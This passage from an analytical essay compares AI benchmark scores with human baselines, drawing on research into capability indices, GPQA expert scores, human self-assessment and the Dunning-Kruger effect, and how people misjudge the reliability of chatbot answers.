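Removing the eight benchmarks avoids this problem by leaving out most of the tests on which people do well and models have struggled. That's reasonable for a scale of technical and scientific skill, which is how the Lab describes the result. But it means models passed the average person in 2022 only on the kinds of test that remained.

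One reader objected that the claims were in some sense clearly untrue, because average people, skilled generalists and experts are all still employable. The Lab replied that its results didn't mean models could replace anyone, and that experts had actually taken these tests and done worse than the leading models. That reply is fair for GPQA Diamond, but no one got the 89.8% on MMLU by taking the test.

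Employment isn't a very good test either, since employers can be slow to adopt a technology that would work. The reader was right about the names, though, because "domain expert" describes a person with a career's worth of skills, but the group's position on the scale comes from two multiple-choice exams.

The nearly equal gaps between the first three groups also needn't reflect equal steps in ability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, so going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same improvement as going from 115 to 130.

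### The case for a single scale

The index is a defensible scale for comparing models with each other, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Ho and colleagues found that their single number explained 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

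Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one component captures about half of the variation across benchmarks. That is close to the 40% to 60% that g, the general intelligence factor, explains in people, but the similarity does not by itself justify treating a model's general score like a person's.

But a strong common factor among models doesn't show where people fall on it. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on a knowledge test, and 10%, 20% and 30% on a puzzle test, so that either score predicts the other exactly. The same pattern predicts that a person who scores 30% on the knowledge test will fail every puzzle, but that person might solve 85% of them. In the equation above, people and models could have the same loadings but different intercepts, and comparing their levels would still be wrong.

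The index's own link to software work shows the problem. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability predicts its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, with this formula:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. For a capability of 2.54, the formula gives about two hours of mostly software work. That's plausible for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It's absurd for the human experts at the same point, many of whom are scientists who may never have written a program. (The Lab refitted the scale slightly, so the conversion is rough, but no small adjustment would turn a chemist into a programmer.)

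The correlation among models may also arise because something else raises all the scores. Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its correlations, since models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Sühr and colleagues suspect that the common factor may reflect little more than a model's size and the amount of its training data.

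*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis from the University of Oxford, tested whether model size explained why models that did well on one kind of reasoning puzzle tended to do well on others. It used the scores of 4,395 public models, all from before March 2025, on 19 kinds of puzzle. The average correlation between kinds was 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after adjusting for model size. One factor explained 72% of the variation that the puzzles shared, and the thesis concluded that this factor was a stand-in for size.

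The results don't support that conclusion very well. Size explained less than half of the variation in the factor, and a correlation of 0.48 remained without it. The dominant factor did disappear in the thesis's preferred analysis, which took account of size and assumed an S-shaped relation between ability and score. But when the thesis assumed the S-shaped relation without taking account of size, the largest factor shrank just as much, to 41%. So the S-shaped curve probably removed the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. The preferred analysis predicted scores on puzzles left out of the fitting slightly better on average than an earlier method, but the difference could easily be chance.

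Desai, Truong and colleagues asked in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026) whether benchmarks with different names measure different things. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. On the whole, a model's rank on one reasoning benchmark matched its rank on another reasoning benchmark no more closely than its rank on a knowledge benchmark, although a closer match would be expected if "reasoning" and "knowledge" were separate abilities.

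The researchers then tried to predict individual answers, giving each model either one ability for a pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Using separate abilities improved the score by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, and by slightly more, 0.016, for two reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect a difference when there is one, since using separate abilities for refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones improved the score by 0.062.

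Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject. Rankings on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, were closer to those on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

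These results support ranking models on a single scale, but they weaken the claim that a high "reasoning" score shows reasoning in particular. People who know more don't necessarily reason better. A retired lawyer may know far more than a bright teenager but be slower at unfamiliar puzzles. A model that beats both of them on a reasoning benchmark may have done so partly by using knowledge.

Two abilities can rise together without being the same ability, just as arms and legs both get longer as a child grows. Desai and colleagues didn't remove the general improvement from model to model before looking for differences, and they suggest that future work should. They also left out tasks that take more than one exchange, so their results provide little evidence about long pieces of work.

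Whether the common factor supports predictions about untested tasks depends on its cause. According to Epoch AI, models may have one deep ability that improves everything at once, or many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. If there is one deep ability, a high general score is a reason to expect success on a new kind of task, as it is for a person. If there are many separate abilities, a high score is a reason to expect success only on tasks like those the developers worked on.

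Epoch AI found a little evidence for the second view. After the general component, the next largest one put Anthropic's Claude models at one end. They were unusually good at operating computers and comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which matched Anthropic's priorities at the time. This component was only borderline significant, and most of the models are now old. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for, but outsiders can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for a model because they don't know what its training data contained.

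### One model against one specialist

Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores on its index even if they are very capable in their own field. A human specialist would have the same problem. Suppose a cardiologist could get 95% on five medical subjects in MMLU and 45% on the other 52, for an average of 49%. A model that got 85% on every subject would average 36 points more than her, even though she would score ten points higher on the five medical subjects.

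Comparing the model with a panel of specialists, one for each subject, reverses the result. If each specialist scored 95% in their own subject, the model would lose in all 57 subjects, even though its average might be higher than any person's. MMLU's expert baseline of 89.8% is close to such a panel because it combines estimates of excellent scores in every subject. A model that scores just below this baseline could accurately be described as worse than human experts or as having broader knowledge than any of them.

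The mix of questions also affects the score. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and only 303 chemistry questions. A model that answered 90% of the law questions and 60% of the chemistry questions correctly would score about 86% on the two subjects combined. One that answered 80% of the law questions and 95% of the chemistry questions correctly would score about 82%. The first model scores higher only because the benchmark has so many more law questions.

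Some work depends mainly on breadth. A reference librarian can't know what the next visitor will ask, and a rural doctor may have no specialist to send a patient to. Breadth also helps with problems that span several fields, such as a drug patent dispute involving chemistry, medicine and law. Suppose solving it requires one right answer from each field. A model that is right 85% of the time in each would get all three right about 61% of the time. A specialist who is right 95% of the time in her own field and 45% in the others would do so only 19% of the time. Three specialists, one from each field, would succeed 86% of the time, but someone would have to identify the right specialists and pay all three.

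Specialists don't always outperform models in their own fields either. The Lab's comparison suggests that models had caught up with them on closed-ended science questions by 2025. The case for using a specialist is stronger when the work takes days, or when a mistake would have serious consequences and nobody else will catch it.

Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluations should measure generality instead of intelligence. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a range of tasks, which makes sense if the range matches what people will use the model for. They also propose a formula that gives a higher score to a model that succeeds at everything up to some level of difficulty and then fails than to one that fails at some easy tasks and succeeds at some harder ones. As printed, though, the formula gives lower scores to more capable systems. A system that can do every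 task up to twice the difficulty another can manage gets only about a third of the other's generality score. The formula could still help to compare systems of similar overall ability, such as the clerk and the program.

Broad knowledge is also more useful when the user can tell which answers to check. The clerk's employer can check the foreign taxes and leave the invoice totals alone. With the program, he would have to check the totals too, and might end up doing most of the bookkeeping himself unless the program could flag the entries likely to be wrong.

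## How well people know what they know

A self-assessment is a person's own judgement of how much they know or how well they did. People rely on each other's self-assessments all the time, as when a clerk tells her employer which of her entries to check. Psychologists have spent decades comparing self-assessments with test scores, grades and supervisors' ratings. They have found that self-assessments match these measures only loosely, though much better for some abilities than for others.

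### A weak correlation

Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.29 between how people rated their ability and how they performed. If ratings and performance both follow bell curves, this means that when you pick two people at random, the one who rates herself higher will perform better about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

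The same conversion gives these figures for particular abilities:

| Ability | Correlation | How often the more confident of two people is better |
|---|---|---|
| Using a language | 0.63 | 72% |
| Academic work | 0.33 | 61% |
| Job skills | 0.26 | 58% |
| Medical skills | 0.22 | 57% |
| Nonverbal skills | 0.09 | 53% |

Zell and Krizan think feedback explains the top and bottom rows. A tourist who orders soup in Italian and gets a salad finds out that he made a mistake, but someone who judges from a stranger's face that the stranger is lying usually doesn't find out whether the judgment was right. This guess is plausible, but they didn't test it, and each of those two rows comes from a single meta-analysis.

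People also judge themselves more accurately when the question is specific. The correlation was 0.28 when they rated a particular skill and 0.18 when they rated themselves in general. If you ask people how athletic they are, swimmers can think of swimming and runners of running, and they can all rate themselves highly. That's harder to do when the question is about free throws in basketball. Correlations were also higher for familiar tasks than unfamiliar ones (0.32 against 0.26), and for simple tasks than complex ones (0.32 against 0.20). Each of those comparisons came from only two meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan didn't test whether the differences could be due to chance.

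People judged themselves about as accurately before taking the test as afterwards. The correlation between their ratings and their scores was 0.27 for ratings made beforehand and 0.29 for ratings made afterwards. Zell and Krizan suggest that people's opinions of themselves affect how they experience the test. Two students with the same score can come away with different impressions, because the one who thinks she's bad at the subject finds the test harder.

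A correlation shows whether people can rank themselves against one another, but not whether they overrate their knowledge. If every student in a class overestimated her mark by exactly 20 points, the correlation between estimated and actual marks would still be a perfect 1. To find out whether people overrate what they know, researchers have to compare the ratings with a measure on the same scale.

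### Explaining a zipper

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own understanding by having them rate it twice, with some hard questions in between. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers.

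Next they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of how four of those things work. They then answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People thought they understood zippers, but they rated their understanding lower after they had to explain what the slider does to the teeth. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and researchers have since found it in children and in experts.

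The participants overrated their knowledge of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely reason is that people can quickly check whether they know a capital by trying to recall its name. They have no such quick check for an explanation, and can easily mistake a clear mental picture of a zipper closing for an explanation of how zippers work.

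People may also mistake knowing how to use a thing for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. She wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves carry music. If people interpret the researcher's question the same way, a high first rating may be a fair answer to the easier question of how well they can use the thing.

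In three studies, people who tried to explain one thing then reported knowing less about quite different things (Meyers, Budge and colleagues, 2023, *Broad effects of shallow understanding*). After trying to explain a zipper, for instance, they gave themselves lower ratings for how snow forms. This is evidence against what researchers had assumed for two decades, that writing an explanation lowers people's ratings of their own knowledge by revealing particular gaps.

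People who fail to explain how a zipper works don't learn from that failure what they don't know about snow. Perhaps they conclude that they overrate their knowledge in general, which would be sensible. Or perhaps they only then realise how much detail the researchers want, and start using the scale more strictly. In the second case, part of the fall in ratings would come from the stricter standard, and the first ratings would be less mistaken than they look. Rozenblit and Keil trained participants on the scale to prevent this, but a few examples may not convey how demanding a full explanation is.

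### Experts who know too much

It's hard to catch someone overrating their knowledge of real things without giving them a long test. Asking about things that don't exist is quicker. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how much they knew about personal finance in general, and then how well they knew a list of financial terms. Some of the terms were fake, such as "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*.

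The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the fake terms. This link held independently of how much they actually knew, so it seems to come from their opinion of their own expertise. Real knowledge could otherwise have explained it, since someone who knows about fixed-rate mortgages might honestly find "fixed-rate deduction", another fake term, familiar. The link was also specific to the subject, since people who thought they knew a lot of biology overclaimed in biology in particular.

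People might also have been showing off. To check, Atir and colleagues warned some participants that the list included made-up terms, and the link was just as strong. In a last experiment, quoted in MindBlog's *Overclaiming* (2015), they gave people an easy or a hard geography quiz. Those who took the easy quiz felt more expert and were more likely to say they had heard of places that don't exist. The quiz can't have taught them about those places, so this is good evidence that feeling expert causes some of the overclaiming.

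These participants rated themselves as experts, but many may not have been. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) asked people with formal training how well they could explain various topics, then had them write the explanations and rate themselves again, much as in the zipper study. People with more education judged themselves accurately on topics that were merely familiar but overrated themselves on topics from the field they had studied.

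Oddly, education helps people judge what they know in every subject except the one they studied. *The Curse of Expertise* attributes this to forgetting. An engineer who could calculate the load on a bridge at 22 remembers that she could do it, but may not notice that she has since forgotten the details. If forgetting is the explanation, the problem should be smaller for people who use their training every day, because they get regular reminders of what they have forgotten.

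### Looking it up

People can also mistake what they could look up for what they know. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, report nine experiments on this. Some participants searched the internet for explanations of everyday things and others didn't. Afterwards, both groups rated how well they could answer questions on subjects the searches hadn't covered. Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings.

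According to a summary quoted on the blog Information Literacy (2015), the effect remained when both groups spent the same time and saw the same content, so the searchers hadn't just read more. It wasn't a general rise in confidence either. In one version, participants predicted how active their brains would be while they answered the unrelated questions, and the searchers expected more activity. The effect appeared even when the searches hadn't turned up an answer.

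A separate team, Eliseev and Marsh (2023), replicated the basic result in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*. In four experiments, some people searched for explanations and others read the same explanations without searching. The searchers rated their own explanatory ability higher.

Eliseev and Marsh then tested which part of searching was responsible. Pictures on the web pages made no difference. But when people who hadn't searched saw a list of results with short previews before they read the explanations, they became as confident as the searchers. Seeing part of the text beforehand may make it feel familiar when people read it properly, and they may mistake that feeling for knowledge. This would explain why people overrate their grasp of what they have just read. It less easily explains why they feel better informed about other subjects,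 or after a search that found nothing, so there may be more than one effect.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The best-known claim about self-assessment is that the people who know least are the worst at judging how much they know. It comes from *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), in which Kruger and Dunning gave Cornell University students four tests. In one, 65 students rated how funny some jokes were, and they compared the students' ratings with those of professional comedians. The other tests covered logical reasoning (45 students), grammar (84 students) and card-based logic puzzles (140 students).

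After each test, the students estimated their percentile among their fellow students. On the joke test, the bottom quarter of students were at the 12th percentile on average but rated their ability at the 58th. For the other three tests, the table shows where the bottom and top quarters placed their own scores:

| Test | Bottom quarter: actual | Bottom quarter: estimate | Top quarter: actual | Top quarter: estimate |
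|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 12th | 62nd | 86th | 68th |
| Grammar | 10th | 61st | 89th | 70th |
| Card puzzles | 13th | 53rd | 90th | 79th |

The worst students put themselves only slightly above average, and below where the best students put themselves, so the table doesn't support the common retelling that fools think they're geniuses. The estimates are notable mainly for how little they differ. When Kruger and Dunning asked the students how many of the 20 logical-reasoning questions they had got right, the bottom quarter said 14.2 and the top quarter said 14.0. The real figures were 9.6 and 16.9.

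Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that people who lack a skill carry a "dual burden", because they need the same knowledge to do a task and to see whether they have done it well. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it, and then won't notice the mistake on rereading.

Some weeks after the grammar test, they tested the idea by asking the top and bottom quarters to mark five other students' papers. The marks the top quarter gave had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom quarter. After seeing the other papers, the top students raised their estimates of their own rank, apparently because they had assumed that everyone else found the test as easy as they did. The bottom students saw the same range of papers but didn't lower their estimates.

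In the other experiment, half of the students who had done the card puzzles got a ten-minute lesson in how to solve them. All the students then reviewed their own answers and said which were right. In the bottom quarter, students who'd had the lesson judged 9.3 of their 10 answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't. The students who'd had the lesson also lowered their estimate of their score from 5.3 to 1.0, which was close to their actual score, while those who hadn't raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

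This is less impressive than it sounds. The bottom quarter had solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of ten, so nearly all of them must have been using a wrong method throughout. Teaching them the right method was almost like giving them an answer key, which would let anyone mark their own paper. But this is also roughly Kruger and Dunning's point, that these students lacked the knowledge they needed to mark themselves.

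### How the pattern can arise by itself

Critics replied that the pattern in the table would appear even if the worst students judged themselves exactly as well as the best. Luck can produce part of it. Suppose a hundred people of equal ability know they are equal, so they all put themselves at the 50th percentile. When they take a test, luck spreads out their scores. The unluckiest 25 end up at about the 12th percentile on average, so they seem to overrate themselves by 38 points, and the luckiest 25 seem to underrate themselves by as much. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which a group picked for extreme scores tends to be less extreme on another measure, including their own estimates.

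Kruger and Dunning knew about regression, and answered that it should make the top and bottom quarters equally wrong. In their data, the bottom quarter was nearly four times as far off. The answer to that is that people also tend to think they're better than average. Suppose everyone, good or bad, follows the same rule:

estimated percentile = 65 + 0.2 × (actual percentile − 50)

The 65 is a shared optimism, since an average person puts herself at the 65th percentile. The 0.2 means that people have only a faint idea of where they stand. The rule gives these results:

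| Quarter | Actual percentile | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 57.5 | 45 too high |
| Second | 37.5 | 62.5 | 25 too high |
| Third | 62.5 | 67.5 | 5 too high |
| Top | 87.5 | 72.5 | 15 too low |

The bottom quarter is three times as far off as the top, much like the real results, even though everyone in this table has equal insight. The best students are closer to the truth only because their actual standing happens to be closer to the estimate everyone gives. *You're probably overestimating how well you understand* reports on more elaborate simulations by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, which found that two assumptions of this kind can reproduce most of the patterns in careful studies.

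Defenders of the effect have a good answer to the argument from luck. Researchers can sort people by one measure and compare their estimates with another, so that an unlucky score doesn't put anyone in the bottom group. A reply in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes a study that sorted students by their grades in earlier courses and found a somewhat smaller effect. This doesn't settle the matter, because the rule above doesn't involve luck and would also survive the test.

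Low scorers overestimate themselves even if regression to the mean explains the whole pattern, as a comment in IASE's *Statisticians React to the News* points out. That may be all that matters to an employer deciding whether to believe a weak applicant's account of himself. The dispute is about whether low scorers are also worse than high scorers at judging themselves.

### Looking for worse judgement

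*The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (Gignac and Zajenkowski, 2020) proposes two ways to test between the explanations. If people with low ability have less insight, their self-estimates should be more scattered, because they are closer to guessing. A graph of self-estimates against ability should also be curved, and flattest at the low end, where people are least able to tell how their ability differs from one another's.

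They tried this with intelligence tests on 929 people and found neither. The correlation between a person's measured intelligence and the size of the scatter was −0.05, close to zero, and a straight line fitted the data as well as a curve did.

Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, thinks this may be due to how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted the answers. Participants rated their intelligence compared with other people's by marking one of 25 boxes, which the researchers turned into IQ scores in equal steps from 40 to 160. Box 20 became an IQ of 135, higher than 99% of people have. Hiller thinks someone who marks box 20 out of 25 more likely means she's brighter than about 80% of people, which is an IQ of about 112.

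He is probably right about what people mean, though he admits he didn't test it. It's less clear that his scale would rescue the Dunning-Kruger effect. On his scale, one box is worth about 1.5 IQ points near the middle and about 4 near the top. That would bend the graph upwards at the high end, as Kruger and Dunning's theory predicts. But it would also spread out the estimates of people who rate themselves highly, whereas the theory predicts more scatter among the less able.

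Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, made a more direct comparison. They treated a test-taker as someone who starts with a belief about her own ability and updates it as she works through the questions. She can't be sure which answers are right, so the model includes a probability, ε, of misjudging each one. Then

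chance of thinking an answer is right = (1 − ε) × chance it is right + ε × chance it is wrong

If ε is 0.4 for everyone, someone with 4 right answers out of 20 will think she has about 8.8 (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 16), and someone with 16 right will think she has 11.2. So the low scorer overestimates and the high scorer underestimates, even though they're equally good at judging their answers. The starting belief pulls both estimates further towards the score they expected.

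In the rival version, ε is larger for people with lower scores, as Kruger and Dunning would expect. The two versions differ most for very high and very low scorers, who are rare, so Jansen and colleagues repeated the tests with large online samples, 3,515 people for grammar and 3,543 for logical reasoning. On both tests, the version in which low scorers are worse at judging their answers fitted the data better, by far more than chance would explain.

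It was still a small difference. In the best fit for grammar, ε falls from 0.45 for someone who gets everything wrong to 0.35 for someone who gets everything right. In logical reasoning it falls from 0.50, which is pure guessing, to 0.35. Putting the grammar figures into the sum above raises the low scorer's estimate from 8.8 to only about 9.2. Letting ε vary cut the model's total squared error by about 1% in grammar and 1.6% in logical reasoning. (The values of ε shouldn't be taken too literally, since the model can get a similar effect by making people slower to change their minds about their ability.)

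Careless participants could also have produced some of the difference, because someone who clicks at random will score badly and then make up an estimate. Jansen and colleagues probably removed most of these participants by dropping anyone who failed a check on the instructions or finished in under five minutes. So Kruger and Dunning seem to have been right that low scorers are worse judges of their own answers, but most of the overestimate would be there even if low scorers judged their answers as well as everyone else.

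People aren't overconfident about everything. Kruger and Dunning point out that hardly anyone overrates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine. To overestimate yourself, you need to know enough to come up with an answer that seems right. Almost everyone can do that with a grammar question, and if nobody marks the answer, they may not find out that it was wrong.

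## How people's self-assessment affects judgements of AI

An expert who misses a benchmark question may attribute the miss to carelessness, and the benchmark's makers then have to decide whether it should count. Someone who asks a chatbot about history has to decide whether she knows enough to judge whether the answer is right. The expert and the chatbot user are both assessing their own knowledge, and their misjudgements affect what other people believe about AI.

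### Four expert scores for one benchmark

GPQA, which came out in November 2023, is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with a web search. Specialists wrote the questions, and two other specialists in the same field tried each one, picking the official answer 65% of the time. People with or studying for PhDs in other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question.

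Specialists who checked GPQA's questions disagreed with the official answer 35% of the time, either because they made mistakes or because the questions were faulty. GPQA used the specialists' written comments about their answers to distinguish the two. In a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist admitted a mistake. Counting those answers as right raises the specialists' accuracy from 65% to about 74% (65 + 0.25 × 35).

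The 74% figure is a useful estimate of how many questions have an answer that specialists accept, which is what the makers wanted to know. But it's an unfair human baseline, because models aren't allowed to see the official answer and retract their careless mistakes.

Hindsight can also make people too ready to blame themselves. On one question about quantum computing, the first validator blamed their wrong answer on their own carelessness. The second noticed that the question was badly worded, and one of its formulas contained an error. A physicist later said the official answer was still recognisably the right one. The first validator may therefore have been right to take the blame, but had overlooked the faults in the question.

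Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified for Diamond if both validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. The validators scored 81.2% on this subset. OpenAI later recruited its own experts with PhDs, who scored only 69.7%.

Much of the difference probably comes from using the same answers twice, first to choose the questions and then to score the experts. Suppose every specialist has a 65% chance of getting each of 100 questions right. Two validators will both be right on about 42 of them. If the makers keep only those 42, the validators' score on them is 100%, but new specialists will still get about 65%. Diamond's rule allowed some validator mistakes, so its validators scored below 100%. Choosing questions this way also removes some faulty ones, which may be why OpenAI's experts did slightly better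 than 65%.

The experts' qualifications may matter too. The validators had or were studying for PhDs in the field of the question. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says that the company's experts had PhDs, but not whether each of them answered only questions in their own field. Outsiders, such as biologists answering physics questions, scored 21.9% on Diamond. If specialists get 81.2% in their own field and 21.9% elsewhere, they would average about 69% with one question in five from outside their field. There's no evidence that this happened, but it would explain the whole gap.

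OpenAI announced that its o1 model was the first to surpass human experts on GPQA Diamond, but that depends on which experts are the baseline. o1 scored 77.3%, above the 69.7% scored by OpenAI's experts and below the 81.2% scored by experts who had helped to choose the questions. OpenAI's experts had no part in that choice, so their score is the fairer baseline. But o1 got 92.8% in physics and only 64.7% in chemistry, and OpenAI didn't publish its experts' scores by subject, so o1 could have scored lower than the chemists despite beating the experts overall. OpenAI added that the results didn't make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

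People still mix these figures up. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 65% as the experts' score on GPQA Diamond, though that is their score on the larger set. The UK government's *GPQA* page credits the 69.7% to the original paper rather than to OpenAI.

The mix-ups no longer affect whether models or specialists score higher. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the best models tested score about 95%, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new ones. "Expert-level" on GPQA now means that a model picks the official answer more often than a second specialist would, on four-option questions that most clever outsiders get wrong. That is impressive, but some of the questions are probably still faulty, so near the top of the scale a higher score may partly reflect better guesses about what the question writer had in mind.

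### Guessing what else a model can do

The non-experts who took GPQA were clever and had plenty of time, but still got most of the answers wrong. Anyone judging a model on an unfamiliar subject has the same difficulty. One way around this is to test the model on a familiar subject and generalise from the results.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to get a question right, then saw its answer to a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from MMLU and a set of harder tasks.

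For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other. When it did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict them fairly well. It predicts that seeing a wrong answer changes people's expectations about another question 46% of the time, and seeing a right answer 32%. In one example, a model's success on a basic question about colours hardly affects what people expect of it in chemistry, but a failure does.

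It is sensible to expect a person who solves one problem to solve a similar one, but this expectation can fail with a model. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly tracked which positions some football players had swapped, then failed on an almost identical problem. Seeing the first answer had raised people's expectations for the second.

Vafa and colleagues point out that a better model can cause more mistakes. Suppose a user has ten questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, in increasing order of difficulty. One model can do only arithmetic, so she uses it only for that and gets ten right answers. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. She sees it solve a hard problem, assumes it can solve the easier ones, and gives it all thirty questions. She gets twenty right answers and ten wrong ones. Whether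 she is better off depends on how much harm the wrong answers do.

To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's expectations would match their results. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569 out of 1) when right and wrong answers had equal weight, but lowest (0.379) when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it might for someone who needs to be 99% sure before relying on a model. The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence.

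The evidence for that is weak. The best model in the second comparison, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392, and a gap of 0.013 could easily be chance in a sample of 500 pairs of questions. Also, when wrong answers count 99 times as much, the score depends almost entirely on the share of a model's failures that people foresee, and hardly at all on how often the model fails. Suppose people foresee 39% of one model's failures and 38% of another's. The first model gets the better score even if it fails on 60 questions in 100 and the second fails on only 20. But users would fail to foresee about 37 of the first model's failures and only about 12 of the second's.

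The study is better evidence about people than about which models are risky, because all eight models in it are obsolete. People may still expect a model that can do hard things to do easy ones.

### Judging an answer by how it sounds

People can also judge an answer by its explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read models' answers to MMLU and trivia questions, along with explanations, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

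The models' internal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time, but the participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, not much better than chance.

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people trust a model's answers more but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure". They were better at spotting errors when the researchers counted only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence.

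Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the MMLU questions, partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. As a result, GPT-3.5 got only 55% of the set right, and someone who correctly expected it to do better on ordinary questions would have seemed to overestimate it.

The participants could underrate the models too. On the MMLU questions they also gave their own final answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases, so overruling it lowered their accuracy.

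Most of these participants weren't specialists in the subjects, so the study doesn't show how much better specialists would have done. The novelist Michael Crichton told a story about a physicist who reads a newspaper article about physics, sees that it's full of mistakes, then turns the page and believes an article about foreign affairs. Crichton called this Gell-Mann amnesia, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. If he was right, a doctor who catches a chatbot making medical mistakes may still trust it on tax law.

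Crichton's evidence for this was anecdotal. The finding that most answers don't change people's expectations about unrelated questions fits his story, but the participants in that study weren't specialists judging their own field. The doctor may also be right, since a model can be bad at medicine and good at tax law. A proper test would have the same people judge answers inside and outside their field, while someone else checked which answers were correct.

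Sarah Constantin's *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019) describes how she noticed nothing wrong when she skimmed samples written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In one sample, unicorns had a single distinctive horn in one sentence and four horns in the next. In another, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. She thought a sample on Spanish history was obviously absurd because the subject interested her, but one on video games, which she didn't care about, seemed fine.

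People tend to know more about what interests them, so skimming could produce something like Gell-Mann amnesia even if nobody forgets anything. But these are one reader's impressions. Constantin also wrote that job applicants all seemed bright to her in conversation, although most couldn't solve a simple maths problem. Several readers replied that they could usually tell how clever someone was by talking to them.

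Paying attention probably helps readers spot errors less now than it did in 2019, because current models rarely contradict themselves in obvious ways. If a model gives the wrong dose of a drug in an otherwise sensible paragraph, even a careful reader won't notice unless they know the right dose.

### Scoring yourself after using AI

When someone solves a problem with a chatbot's help, the result depends on both of them. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, on every problem. They solved 13.0 on average but thought they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT solved 13.7 by itself.

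In a second experiment, with 452 people, the researchers included a group without AI, which let them check whether AI makes people overrate themselves. They also promised participants extra money for accurate estimates.

| Group | Problems solved | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People overrated themselves about as much with AI as without it. ChatGPT raised their scores by about three and a half problems, and they raised their estimates of their own scores by the same amount.

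The participants also overrated ChatGPT. Before the first experiment, they expected it to solve 16.5 of the 20 problems by itself. After working with it, they thought it would have solved 17.7, which was further from the true figure of 13.7. Some people must have entered impossible numbers above 20, but the estimates also rose in the groups where nobody seems to have done so. Nobody had told the participants which answers were right, so they probably relied on how convincing ChatGPT sounded.

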